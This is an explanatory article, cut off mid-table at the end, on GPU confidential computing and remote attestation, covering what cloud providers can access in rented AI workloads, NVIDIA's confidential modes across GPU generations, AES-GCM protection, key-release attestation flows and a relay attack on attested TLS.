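# GPU confidential computing and remote attestation: what a cloud provider can still see, change and stop in an AI workload

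## What a cloud provider can reach in a rented AI workload

Confidential computing is a set of hardware features that block a machine's owner from accessing a running program and its data. Intel and AMD offer it on their server processors. NVIDIA, the dominant maker of AI chips, extended it to graphics processing units (GPUs) with its H100, and early users could try it from July 2023. A companion technique, remote attestation, lets a customer check remotely what a machine is and what it runs before trusting it with secrets.

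AI models run mostly on GPUs, chips that perform thousands of arithmetic operations at once. Many organisations rent GPUs by the hour, which creates the demand for GPU confidential computing. A trained model is essentially a large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file and knows the model's design can run the model. A company that rents a GPU server therefore puts its weights, its users' prompts and perhaps its training data on equipment someone else controls. The infrastructure owner, usually a cloud provider, controls the physical servers and the software that hosts rented machines. The tenant is the customer whose workload runs there.

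### From the disk to the GPU

Suppose a tenant has adapted a model with eight billion weights, stored at two bytes each in a file of about 16 gigabytes. The tenant rents a virtual machine, a computer defined in software, with one GPU attached and confidential computing switched off. A program called the hypervisor divides the physical server among such machines. The hypervisor and the server's own operating system form the host, which the cloud provider fully controls.

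The file starts on an encrypted disk. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, handles the encryption on the servers that host the rented machines. When the tenant attaches the disk, a key management service decrypts the disk's key, and the storage service uses that key in hypervisor memory. On Nitro servers, according to AWS's *Putting the pieces together*, the key stays on a separate controller card for as long as the disk is attached. In both designs, the provider's equipment decrypts the file, so someone who steals the disk can't read it, but the host handles it in plaintext. The tenant can also encrypt the file before upload and decrypt it inside the virtual machine, but it is then exposed in the machine's memory.

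Encryption likewise prevents someone who taps a network cable from reading the traffic, but the data is still readable on the machines at either end. AWS's *Data protection in Amazon EC2* lists many machine types, including GPU types, that automatically encrypt traffic between them within a region, provided it doesn't pass through a load balancer or similar device. Tenants are responsible for encrypting traffic between their users and their machines.

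Next, the virtual machine loads the weights into CPU memory. The hypervisor allocates this memory and, for an ordinary virtual machine, can read it. Many servers now encrypt their memory by default, which protects against a person who removes or taps the memory modules but not against the host. The processor still decrypts data for any software with permission to read an address, and the hypervisor controls those permissions. Protecting the data from the hypervisor requires a separate key for each virtual machine and hardware that enforces the separation, as in AMD's SEV-SNP.

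The weights travel from CPU memory over PCIe, the link between the processor and add-on cards. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) points out that they cross in plaintext and that an untrusted hypervisor can leak them on the way. Someone in the server room can also capture them with a bus analyser, a common test instrument that sits between the host and the card and records everything that passes, as Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) describe in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, cite research from 2020 and 2021 that reconstructed deep learning models by snooping on memory and PCIe traffic.

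The weights stay in GPU memory while the model serves requests. They have to be unencrypted there, because the GPU computes on plaintext. Prompts and answers pass through the same memory. According to Gu and colleagues, administrators on the host can freely read and modify this memory in normal mode, as well as the registers that control the GPU, through address windows that the card opens to the CPU.

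Several kinds of people could use these openings. An administrator with rights on the hypervisor can read both CPU and GPU memory remotely. Someone who controls the firmware, the code that starts the server and keeps running beneath its operating system, works at a level the operating system cannot inspect. Most servers also have a baseboard management controller, a small second computer with its own network connection. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that it gives technicians full access to the node, including its screen and keyboard, firmware updates and power control. A technician on site can attach an analyser or remove a card. An intruder who takes over any of these positions gains the same access, so a tenant can be at risk even if the provider is trustworthy.

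Cloud providers restrict their own staff's access to customer data. AWS states that its Nitro servers have no mechanism for anyone to log in or read a customer's memory, and that maintenance staff can use only a limited set of logged and audited commands. It says the same protections apply to data that customers send to a GPU. The security firm NCC Group examined these claims for AWS. The restriction is serious and probably enough for many tenants, but the infrastructure owner designed it, operates it and could change it. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a set of design principles from the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, acknowledges that a third party verified the Nitro controls but adds that such controls can be difficult for outsiders to verify.

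### Data in use

Security engineers distinguish data at rest (on a disk), in motion (on a network) and in use (in a computation). Encryption protects the first two well because nobody needs to compute on the data while it is being stored or sent. Running a model consists almost entirely of computation, and according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the operations need direct access to the weights and inputs and yield direct access to the outputs. The decryption key or the decrypted file therefore has to reach the machine, and whoever controls the machine can take it. The two ways to avoid this are to compute on the encrypted numbers without ever decrypting them, or to decrypt them in a place that the infrastructure owner cannot open.

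Homomorphic encryption makes it possible to compute on encrypted numbers, but it is very slow for large models. In *TurboFHE*, You, Yang and colleagues (2026) processed an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens (words or word fragments) with Llama-3-8B, a model the size of the one above. This took 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. Without encryption, an H100 can read 16 gigabytes of weights from its memory in about five milliseconds, so the slowdown is on the order of ten thousand times. Generating the answer adds more time. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports 33 seconds per output token with Llama-2-7B on eight consumer GPUs. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026), which lets the client go offline while the server generates the answer, reports 544 seconds per token with the far smaller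 GPT-2 small. A model owner's main objection is that such systems can protect prompts while leaving the weights exposed. Kanpak and Unat's server holds the weights in plaintext, and *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) expressly leaves them unprotected. Encrypting the weights too would replace multiplications of a plain number by an encrypted one with slower multiplications of two encrypted numbers. In *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption*, Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi (2026) judge existing systems far from practical deployment, while companies already sell services built on hardware-based confidential computing.

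### Trusted execution environments and attestation

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area whose code and data the host should be unable to read or alter because the hardware enforces the boundary. On current servers, the TEE is usually a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine (CVM), running under Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. The processor encrypts the CVM's memory with a key that the hypervisor never holds. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes NVIDIA's confidential mode as extending this boundary to the GPU, so that the model's weights are protected in CPU memory, on the PCIe link and in GPU memory. The GPU still computes on unencrypted weights inside the boundary.

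A TEE removes the hypervisor and the host's operating system from the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware, firmware and software that must behave correctly for the protection to hold. The tenant must still trust the processor, the GPU, their firmware and its own operating system inside the CVM. The CVM holds the data before the GPU does and has full rights to configure the GPU, so an attacker who breaks into the CVM through an ordinary software flaw does not need to defeat the GPU's protection.

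A trusted execution environment (TEE) protects a tenant only if the tenant can tell it from an imitation. A dishonest host could start an ordinary virtual machine, label it confidential and wait for the tenant to send the key. Remote attestation is designed to prevent this, using a few standard cryptographic techniques.

A measurement is a cryptographic hash of firmware, software or configuration, a short value that changes if even one bit of the input changes. A digital signature shows who produced a message and that nobody has changed it since. The signer computes it with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given device or organisation. A second certificate can identify the signer of the first, and so on, forming a chain that ends at a root the checking party already trusts. Gu and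 colleagues found a chain of five certificates in the H100. It runs from the key that signs the GPU's reports, through a key unique to the chip and fused into it during manufacture, up to NVIDIA's own root.

Remote attestation combines these. The hardware signs a list of measurements. A verifier, which may be a program or an outside service, checks the signature and the certificate chain and compares each measurement with its expected value. The tenant in the example would keep the 16-gigabyte file encrypted and release the key to the CVM only after the check succeeds.

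### Who "the provider" is

A real deployment usually involves more than two parties. The model owner wants to keep the weights secret. The data owner supplies the prompts and receives the answers. The tenant rents the machine, and may be the model owner or a company that serves someone else's model. The cloud provider runs the host. The provider may also own the building, with its doors, racks and power supply, or lease space from another firm. The chip maker designs the hardware, signs its firmware and is the root of the certificate chain.

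One company can hold several of these positions at once, which changes what the protection achieves. Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish providers that rent out infrastructure from those that sell answers from a model, as Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI do. The second kind also runs the program that reads the prompts. Shutting out the hypervisor achieves little if that program writes the prompts to a log from inside the TEE, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic want all parties to be able to audit its source code. AWS designs its own Nitro cards and some of its own processors, the Graviton line. When the infrastructure owner also makes the security hardware, the tenant has to rely on the owner for evidence about the owner's own systems.

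Key storage creates another overlap, because many tenants keep their decryption keys in the cloud provider's key management service for convenience. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a scenario in which an attacker takes over the model owner's administrator account at AWS, finds the encrypted weights in storage, edits the key's policy and decrypts the weights, all without attacking any chip. The roles can also be completely reversed. If a model owner installs its model in a customer's own data center, it has to protect the model from the customer.

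### Reading, changing and stopping

An infrastructure owner may be able to read a workload, change it undetected, or stop it. An owner who can read the model's weights can copy them. Changing the workload could mean, for instance, altering the weights or the commands sent to the GPU so that the model gives wrong answers while appearing to work. The owner could stop the workload by cutting power or network access, or by refusing to schedule it.

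Confidential computing aims to prevent a cloud provider from seeing or changing a workload. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe NVIDIA's goals: the host can neither read nor alter the code and data in the virtual machine, and devices attached to the PCIe or memory buses cannot be used to extract data. They place denial of service out of scope and note that software cannot stop a hypervisor from removing a tenant's network access or disconnecting the GPU's power. Gu and colleagues state that whoever controls the host can deny service at will.

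The host can still corrupt the encrypted data that pass through it, but not undetected. In confidential mode, each message between the CVM and the GPU carries a cryptographic tag. If anyone alters the message, the tag no longer matches, decryption fails and the software reports an error. Tampering that might have produced a wrong answer therefore interrupts the workload instead, which the provider could have done anyway. Stopping the machine should not expose its data either. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the hypervisor cannot reach the keys that protect the memory, and the hardware destroys those keys when the virtual machine shuts down or the GPU resets.

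## What the chip makers' specifications promise

Intel and AMD protect a confidential virtual machine (CVM) inside the processor and in the memory that the processor encrypts. A GPU is outside that boundary, and by default the CVM gives it no access to private memory, as with any other add-on card. GPU confidential mode therefore has to connect the CVM to a protected area on the GPU across a link that the host controls.

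University and industry researchers had proposed such designs before NVIDIA sold one. Graviton (2018) changed the part of the GPU that processes commands, and HIX (2019) changed the link between CPU and GPU. Nobody outside NVIDIA could alter its chips, so the Graviton team had to test its design in emulation. NVIDIA started from copy protection. Its GPUs already had a memory region for decoded films, and an engine that read from this region could write only back to it or to a secured display output. The H100 applies a similar rule to computation and adds encryption.

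NVIDIA publishes the design only in outline. Gu and colleagues reconstructed much of the rest from patents, open-source drivers and experiments on an H100.

### Why the GPU needs a confidential virtual machine

The NVIDIA driver, the software through which programs control the GPU, runs on the CPU and holds the keys that encrypt traffic between the CPU and GPU. In an ordinary virtual machine, the hypervisor could read those keys from memory and decrypt the traffic. Confidential mode is therefore of little use unless the driver's memory is protected from the host.

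Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP both encrypt the private memory of each confidential virtual machine (CVM) with AES, the standard cipher for bulk data, using an engine in the processor's memory controller. Both also control access to that memory, because a hypervisor might otherwise do damage by overwriting or rearranging encrypted pages it can't read. AMD's processor keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each page, and a separate security processor on the chip manages the keys. Intel uses the TDX module, Intel-signed software that runs in a protected processor mode between the hypervisor and the CVM and controls the CVM's private page tables.

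Nertney and Mandakolathur name AMD's older SEV as the minimum for confidential mode but recommend SEV-SNP because it adds protection against attacks on memory integrity. Both TDX and SEV-SNP let a CVM mark some pages as shared. The CVM's key does not protect these pages, and devices can read and write them. In the standard design, the GPU can reach only these pages of the CVM's memory.

In October 2026 NVIDIA introduced Confidential Bare Metal, which changes the CPU's role. The tenant rents a whole server and runs the host itself, so there is no provider hypervisor to shut out. NVIDIA's documentation places the infrastructure owner outside the trust boundary but leaves the tenant's host software and administrators inside it. According to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), the protection comes from hardware isolation, cryptographic attestation and access controls. A tenant would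 still need to know how well these protect against an owner who controls the firmware and the management controller beneath the tenant's host.

### From power-on to the first computation

The host's administrator turns on confidential mode by changing a setting in a small memory chip attached to the GPU, and the change takes effect at the next GPU reset. The full mode disables the performance counters, which measure the activity of the GPU's parts, because an observer could use them to infer what a workload is doing. A third setting, for developers, keeps the encryption but re-enables the counters. Since the infrastructure owner chooses the setting, the tenant has to confirm it, and the GPU's attestation report shows whether the developer setting is active.

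After the reset, the GPU loads its firmware in a fixed order and checks NVIDIA's signature on each part before running it. According to Gu and colleagues, some boards start with a separate security controller. The sequence then passes through three small processors inside the GPU: the Foundation Security Processor, the GPU System Processor (GSP) and the Secure Processor (SEC2). Part of the GSP's firmware arrives with the driver and passes through unprotected memory, where the host could tamper with it. The GPU copies this firmware into its own memory and verifies the signature there, so altered firmware does not run. Hardware then prevents changes to the loaded firmware until the next reset.

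A valid signature shows that NVIDIA made the firmware, but the firmware may still be out of date. A host could try to load a genuine older version with a known flaw. The tenant can check for this using the measurements in the attestation report.

The GPU also places most of its memory in a protected region and leaves a small part open. A PCIe firewall blocks the address windows through which the host could otherwise read and write the protected region. It also hides most of the control registers, but leaves a few open so the host can manage the card. Another firewall blocks access from other GPUs over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast link between GPUs.

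Even if outsiders cannot reach the protected region, a faulty or malicious program on the GPU could copy secrets from it to unprotected memory. According to Gu and colleagues, the GPU prevents this by barring a compute engine from all unprotected memory once that engine has accessed the protected region. Any attempt to reach unprotected memory then causes a fault. Data leave the protected region through engines with built-in encryption, mainly the copy engines, which move blocks of data between memories.

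When the driver loads inside the CVM, it agrees on keys with the GSP using SPDM, an industry protocol for authenticating hardware, and Diffie–Hellman key exchange. Each side generates a private value, computes a public value from it and sends only the public one. Each then combines its own private value with the other's public value, and both get the same secret. Someone who records the whole exchange cannot compute that secret. The host could still try to impersonate the GPU and run a separate exchange with the driver, so the GPU also has to prove its identity with its certificate.

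The driver and the GPU derive all their working keys from this shared secret. Gu and colleagues list 44 keys for the H100: six for the GSP, six for SEC2 and 32 for the eight copy engines. Each copy engine has separate keys for the operating system's driver and for applications, and for each direction of transfer, so a message recorded in one direction is useless in the other.

In the last step, attestation, software in the CVM checks the GPU's report and sets the GPU to "ready". The GPU accepts no computing work until then. The tenant's own software therefore controls whether the GPU can be used, and the earlier steps are useless unless it checks the report properly.

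### Moving data through the bounce buffer

The 16-gigabyte file of weights is now decrypted inside the CVM. The GPU cannot read the CVM's private memory, and the CVM cannot write directly to the GPU's protected region, so they exchange data through a bounce buffer, an area of shared memory that the host can also see.

The driver encrypts a piece of the file in private memory and writes the result to the bounce buffer. A copy engine fetches it over PCIe, checks that nobody has altered it, decrypts it and stores it in the protected region. This repeats until the whole file has arrived. The copy engine encrypts answers before they leave the protected region, and the driver decrypts them in the CVM.

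Commands also need protection, because a host that could change them might make the GPU run the wrong program even if the data were intact. In the parts of the driver that Gu and colleagues could inspect, SEC2 first checks a set of signed instructions and uses them to set up 16 protected channels. The driver then sends its later commands encrypted, and each channel decrypts them into the protected region before running them. The application layer, CUDA, is closed-source, so Gu and colleagues could only infer how it protects its own commands. They also found that the host can still read some bookkeeping data around messages.

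Applications mostly need no changes to run in confidential mode. For example, NVIDIA's unified memory system automatically moves data between CPU and GPU memory when a program accesses it, and in confidential mode it does the same with encrypted pages.

### How AES-GCM detects altered and replayed messages

NVIDIA encrypts this traffic with AES-GCM, which also produces an authentication tag for each message. Each message uses the secret 256-bit session key *K* and a 96-bit number *N*, the initialization vector, which need not be secret.

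From *K* and *N*, AES generates a stream of bits, *S*, that looks random to anyone without the key. The sender combines *S* with the plaintext *P* by exclusive-or, an operation that flips a bit of *P* wherever *S* contains a one:

*C* = *P* ⊕ *S*(*K*, *N*)

The receiver generates the same stream and applies it to the ciphertext *C*, which flips the bits back.

*N* must never repeat under the same key. If two messages used the same *K* and *N*, an eavesdropper could combine their ciphertexts and the stream would cancel out:

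*C*₁ ⊕ *C*₂ = *P*₁ ⊕ *P*₂

If two messages were encrypted with the same key and initialization vector, anyone who knew or guessed one could read the other. Nertney and Mandakolathur call GCM "somewhat vulnerable" to this reuse. That understates the risk, because a repeated vector can also help an attacker forge authentication tags. The driver and the GPU avoid repetition by increasing *N* after every message.

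Encryption by exclusive-or does not prevent alteration. Flipping a bit of *C* flips the same bit of *P*. In the common 16-bit formats for weights, one bit holds the sign, so a host that knew the layout of the file could turn a chosen positive weight negative without decrypting anything. The authentication tag prevents this. The sender computes it from the ciphertext with the secret key, and the receiver computes it again on arrival. An attacker who changes the ciphertext cannot compute the matching tag without the key. The white paper calls the tag a digital signature, but the same secret key both creates and checks it, so the tag proves nothing to third parties.

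A replay attack resends a genuine message with its valid tag. Suppose the host records message 41 and inserts it again when message 58 is due. The GPU keeps its own count rather than taking *N* from the incoming message, so it checks the old message with the vector for number 58, and the tag does not match. Deleting or reordering messages also fails, because the sender's and receiver's counts no longer agree. Gu and colleagues found that each channel keeps separate counts for the two directions.

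GCM's guarantees weaken as more data is encrypted under one key, long before the 96-bit initialization vector runs out of values, which would take trillions of years at a billion messages per second. Long-running systems therefore replace their keys from time to time, and Nertney and Mandakolathur write that NVIDIA's software does so automatically. According to NVIDIA's notes for software release 580, however, key rotation was not supported for a single Blackwell B200 using a bounce buffer, even though NVIDIA had declared that mode ready for general use.

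### Wiping the GPU

The workload's data are unencrypted inside the protected region, so the GPU has to erase them before anyone else can use the memory. While the workload runs, the driver sends signed commands to overwrite pages that a program has released. SEC2 checks the signature first, which stops the host from altering the commands. When the GPU resets, SEC2 deletes the session keys and wipes the memory before it becomes visible on the bus again.

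The GPU also will not start a second key exchange without a reset. If the driver shuts down and discards its keys, nobody, including the tenant, can reconnect to the data left behind. NVIDIA therefore tells users to keep a small background program running to prevent the driver from unloading when the GPU is idle.

### Generations and modes

NVIDIA introduced confidential mode in its Hopper GPUs, which include the H100 and H200, and continued it in Blackwell and Rubin. The generations differ mainly in how many GPUs can work together and which links carry encrypted traffic.

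| Generation and mode | GPUs in one protected environment | CPU–GPU traffic | GPU–GPU traffic | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, single GPU | 1 | Encrypted, through bounce buffers | None | General release in February 2024 |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe | 8 | Encrypted, through bounce buffers | Unencrypted NVLink | Supported from driver 570 |
| Blackwell, single GPU | 1 | Encrypted, through bounce buffers | None | General release for the B200 with release 580 |
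| Blackwell, multiple GPUs | Up to 8 | Encrypted, through bounce buffers | Encrypted NVLink | Listed for HGX B200 and B300 servers |
| Blackwell with TDISP/IDE | 1, or up to 8 | Encrypted PCIe link with direct access to CVM memory | Encrypted NVLink if several GPUs | Designed, but not supported in driver 590 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72, with 36 CPUs | Encrypted | Encrypted NVLink | Hardware generally available on Oracle Cloud since October 2026 |

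Large models often need several GPUs, which constantly exchange intermediate results. In Protected PCIe mode on Hopper, these results cross NVLink in plaintext. Gu and colleagues attribute this to performance considerations and note that an attacker who could intercept traffic on the links or at the switches between the GPUs might read or alter it. The mode limits the exposure by assigning all eight GPUs to a single CVM, so no other tenant uses the same switches, but someone with physical access to the server remains a concern. The white paper's statement that everything entering or leaving the GPU must be encrypted does not hold for this mode.

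According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, Blackwell-based HGX B200 and B300 servers protect up to eight GPUs with NVLink encryption. For confidential containers, NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* requires every GPU on the server to be in confidential mode and to belong to the same virtual machine. A provider using this setup therefore cannot divide the server's GPUs among several customers or mix protected and unprotected work on them.

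### Direct access in place of bounce buffers

Bounce buffers require software to encrypt each transfer and copy it through shared memory. Gu and colleagues point out that this also makes mistakes more likely, because developers must decide which data to protect and may overlook some. Two industry standards offer an alternative. TDISP defines how a device joins a CVM's trusted environment, and IDE encrypts and authenticates traffic on the PCIe link itself.

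With TDISP, a trusted component on the CPU side contacts its counterpart in the GPU, verifies the GPU's identity and measurements, and passes the evidence to the CVM. If the CVM accepts the evidence, the GPU can read and write the CVM's private memory directly. The processor blocks devices that the CVM has not admitted. Intel's version is TDX Connect and AMD's is SEV-TIO. The CPU and the GPU must support the standards, and any PCIe switch between them must let IDE traffic through.

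Giving the GPU direct access to the private memory of a tenant's confidential virtual machine (CVM) makes the GPU part of the CVM's trusted computing base. A compromised GPU could then access that memory, whereas with a bounce buffer it can see only what the CVM has placed in shared memory or sent to it.

Nertney and Mandakolathur describe TDISP/IDE as an option for Blackwell in one place and as a future feature in another. The driver notes that Gu and colleagues cite show that Hopper and Blackwell both still used only bounce buffers as of driver 590. Linux gained initial support for encrypted PCIe links and device authentication in version 6.19, released in February 2026, with more planned for later versions.

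### Vera Rubin and what is on sale

Rubin is NVIDIA's third GPU generation with a confidential mode. Its largest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, combines 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 of NVIDIA's Vera CPUs in one rack. NVIDIA's product page describes the whole rack, including the links between chips, as one security domain. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* and VentureBeat both report that every bus in the rack is encrypted. A model too large for eight GPUs could then run inside a single protected environment.

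Customers who can rent NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 systems may not be able to rent them in confidential mode. The financial news site 24/7 Wall St. (2026) reports in *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Goes Live on Oracle Cloud at Gigawatt Scale* that customers have been able to rent the systems on Oracle's cloud since October 27, 2026. *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* (Tech Edition) lists eleven cloud providers that are adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing, including Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave and IBM Cloud. Oracle is not on that list, which may be incomplete.

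According to Sina, NVIDIA's October announcement extended support to Grace Blackwell NVL72, an older rack system, and to two eight-GPU Rubin systems. Grace is NVIDIA's own CPU and has neither TDX nor SEV-SNP, which may explain why support for it arrived together with the bare-metal option. For now, a tenant has to check the exact combination of GPU, CPU, driver and cloud service, because the chip generation alone does not determine whether the protection is available.

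AMD, Google and Amazon also design AI accelerators, but much of their role in confidential computing is outside those chips. AMD supplies SEV-SNP and SEV-TIO, which provides the CPU side of direct device access. TDISP is a general standard, so other makers' accelerators could join a CVM in the same way. Google Cloud rents out NVIDIA's hardware and is extending its confidential computing support to machines with Grace Blackwell racks. Amazon relies on Nitro's controls to restrict staff access.

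### Whether the GPU's memory is encrypted

Gu and colleagues write that code and data must be in plaintext in GPU memory while the GPU processes them. But some descriptions say that Blackwell encrypts the GPU's memory itself. A passage in NVIDIA's white paper also suggests this, since it mentions keys that encrypt and decrypt both the virtual machine's memory and the GPU's.

The more detailed evidence favours Gu and colleagues. In the white paper's account of the data flow, which covers both Hopper and Blackwell, the GPU moves data into its protected memory, decrypts it and then processes it. The additional encryption described for Blackwell applies to NVLink and the PCIe link, which carry data between chips. NVIDIA deliberately left the H100's memory unencrypted because it considered the memory chips, which sit in the same package as the processor, safe from common physical attack tools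 such as interposers.

The experiments by Gu and colleagues cannot rule out memory encryption in Blackwell. The researchers tested only an H100, and a memory controller can encrypt data without software detecting it, as the controllers in Intel's and AMD's processors do. But the white paper describes no memory encryption engine for either generation, and NVIDIA would have strong reason to advertise one. Most likely, access controls protect the GPU's memory in both generations, and "encrypted" refers to data moving in or out. Reports that Rubin encrypts every bus also concern data in transit.

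Whether the GPU's memory is encrypted makes little difference to an administrator working remotely, because the firewall blocks the host either way. It matters to an attacker who can open the GPU's package and tap the connections to its memory, because on an H100 the attacker would find plaintext.

### The threats NVIDIA includes and excludes

Nertney and Mandakolathur list five kinds of threat that confidential mode is meant to withstand: software attacks, basic physical attacks, loading of outdated software, attacks on the cryptography, and rollback or replay of data. They use "basic physical attacks" to mean interposers on buses such as PCIe and DDR, the standard type of server memory. An interposer is a device placed in a connection to observe or alter the traffic.

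According to Gu and colleagues, an attacker under this threat model can control the host's firmware, operating system and hypervisor, and can record and change traffic between the CPU and the GPU. The attacker can also try to install different GPU firmware, assign the GPU to another CVM or pull the card out of the server. None of this should expose the workload or let anyone alter it unnoticed.

NVIDIA also restricts the routes that technicians normally use for maintenance. The baseboard management controller can still read general information about the card's health, but it loses all access to tenant data. Confidential mode disables JTAG, a hardware debugging connection. To protect the provider from its customers, NVIDIA blocks tenants from taking lasting administrative control of a GPU and works with cloud companies to ensure that a malicious customer cannot leave a GPU unusable for the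 next customer.

Besides denial of service, NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks. Gu and colleagues give the example of removing a chip's packaging to probe its internal connections or memory, which they consider difficult and likely to destroy the GPU. NVIDIA does not specify how costly or skilled a physical attack must be to count as sophisticated, so the boundary is clear only in extreme cases. The protection covers a bus analyser on the PCIe slot but not an opened chip.

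NVIDIA's promise about DDR memory depends on Intel and AMD, because their processors, not NVIDIA's hardware, encrypt the data that the CVM keeps there. That data includes the session keys for the GPU. NVIDIA says its customers should be safe from attacks that use a memory interposer, but Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks of this kind from what their processors are designed to resist.

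## How attestation decides who receives the keys

A remote tenant cannot see whether the infrastructure owner chose the right GPU mode, installed the agreed firmware and started the agreed virtual machine. The attestation evidence has to show all three before anyone releases the key that decrypts the model weights.

Suppose the owner of the 16-gigabyte model rents a server with an Intel processor and one H100. The owner uploads the encrypted weights and keeps the decryption key in a key service on its own premises.

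### Preparing the image and the policy

The model owner first builds and signs a virtual machine disk image containing the operating system, the NVIDIA driver and the program that runs the model. The owner also writes a policy listing the conditions for releasing the key. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* assigns these tasks to the model owner, and responsibility for the firmware, the host and the GPU's mode to the company that runs the servers.

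Attestation confirms only that this image is running, so the image itself has to be secure. If it allows remote login, anyone with the password can copy the decrypted weights, and every check will still succeed. The sample configuration in NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* therefore disables SSH, the usual remote login program, and has no administrator command line. It also requires the model owner and the platform owner to confirm the image's hash and register it as a reference value before any production key is released.

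### From the random challenge to the key

The infrastructure owner now starts the confidential virtual machine (CVM). A program inside it contacts the verifier, which sends back a nonce, a random number used only once. The CPU and the GPU must both include this number in the evidence they sign. Otherwise, the infrastructure owner could record valid evidence, restart the server with altered software and then send the old evidence. Auditors have found replay problems of this kind.

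The processor then produces a quote, a signed statement of what it loaded when the CVM started. The quote includes a small field where software in the CVM puts the nonce. The verifier checks Intel's signature chain and compares the launch measurement with the hash that the model owner registered. If the verifier checked only the GPU, the host could connect a genuine H100 to an ordinary virtual machine with a doctored driver and read the session keys from memory. Intel (2026) therefore calls GPU-only attestation incomplete. The CPU and the GPU each sign their own evidence, and the approved software in the CVM links the two by collecting both.

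The verifier next checks the GPU's certificate chain. Gu and colleagues found that the GPU supplies the first two of the five certificates. The driver supplies the other three, which belong to NVIDIA's provisioning authority, the GPU model and NVIDIA's root. When the GPU starts, it derives the report-signing key from a secret fused into the chip and measurements of its firmware. The verifier discards the root certificate it receives and uses its own copy, because a compromised driver could otherwise send a chain that ends at an attacker's root. If the verifier did not check the chain, anyone could generate a key and sign a report for a nonexistent GPU.

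A certificate's signature still verifies after someone has stolen the key it certifies, so the verifier checks each certificate's status with NVIDIA's online service. According to NVIDIA's *API Documentation*, the service returns "good", "revoked" or "unknown", and the request can include its own nonce to prevent replay of an old "good" response. Without this check, the verifier could keep accepting a chip indefinitely after its key had leaked. In Intel's sample attestation result, the GPU's certificate chain expires on December 31, 9999, so revocation is in effect the only way to withdraw trust from the chip.

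NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that users stop using a device or software with a revoked certificate and get a replacement. But NVIDIA can also place a certificate on hold, and according to its *GPU Claims*, this produces a warning message. The model owner has to specify in the release policy whether a warning blocks the key.

Once the certificate chain passes, the verifier requests the GPU's attestation report. Gu and colleagues describe 64 measurement records, each holding the hash of a component such as firmware or a configuration. A separate block identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the GPU's startup firmware. The GPU signs the report with its report-signing key. If the verifier didn't check the signature, the host could replace the hashes of altered firmware with the expected ones as the report crossed the untrusted link.

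To find out what the hashes should be, the verifier reads the two version identifiers and downloads NVIDIA's matching lists of reference values, called Reference Integrity Manifests. It checks the signatures on the lists, then compares the records with the reference values one by one. Without this comparison, the report's signature would show only that a genuine GPU had produced the report, and a GPU in an unsafe configuration would receive the key.

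Outdated firmware can still match its reference values, because the verifier chooses the list of values according to the version that the GPU reports. Attestation results can include the driver version. A sample response from NVIDIA's service, reproduced on a wiki of the IETF, an internet standards body, lists driver 535.104.05, and Intel's sample result lists 590.48.01. NVIDIA can revoke the certificate behind an old list, but a model owner who wants to exclude a release with a known flaw should also set a minimum version in the policy.

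In the last step, the key service confirms the requester's identity and the verifier's result, then sends the key to the CVM over an encrypted channel. The CVM decrypts the weights in its private memory and passes them to the GPU through the bounce buffer. The earlier checks would protect nothing if the key service sent the key to any machine that requested it, or if the encrypted channel ended on a different machine from the one that produced the evidence.

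### How a relay can divert the key

TLS, the protocol that secures websites, starts with a handshake. The two sides exchange Diffie–Hellman values, the server proves its identity with a certificate, and both sides derive the keys that encrypt their data. Attested TLS adds attestation evidence to the handshake, so a client can check the server's hardware and software as well as its name.

Suppose the model owner's software tries to connect to the CVM but reaches an attacker's machine. The attacker forwards the random challenge (the nonce) to a genuine CVM and passes back the evidence it returns. The verifier accepts this evidence because it is authentic, fresh and correct. But the encrypted connection ends at the attacker's machine, so the model owner sends the key there. The nonce doesn't prevent this because the attacker relays new evidence rather than replaying old evidence.

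The usual defence is to include in the evidence a value unique to one connection. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, examined seven ways of doing this during the TLS handshake. They used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. In the model, the cryptography is unbreakable and an attacker can intercept, change and send messages at will, so any attack ProVerif finds comes from the protocol's design.

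The property they tested can be written as follows, where *e* is a piece of evidence and *x* and *y* are connection secrets:

accepted(*e*, *x*) ∧ issued(*e*, *y*) ⇒ *x* = *y*

The property requires that if a client accepts evidence on a connection with secret *x*, and a server issued that evidence on a connection with secret *y*, then *x* and *y* are the same. A relay violates this because it involves two connections with different secrets. Sardar and colleagues tested three secrets: the shared Diffie–Hellman secret, the client's key for handshake messages and the client's key for application data. The application key matters most here because it encrypts whatever the client sends after the handshake, including a model's decryption key.

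The table gives the results from *Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, 2026). The "early exporter" is a value that both sides compute from the client's first message.

| Value placed in the evidence | Known users | Tied to the shared secret | Tied to the handshake key | Tied to the application key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client's TLS nonce | Meta's Private Processing | No | No | No |
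| Client's attestation nonce | None listed | No | No | No |
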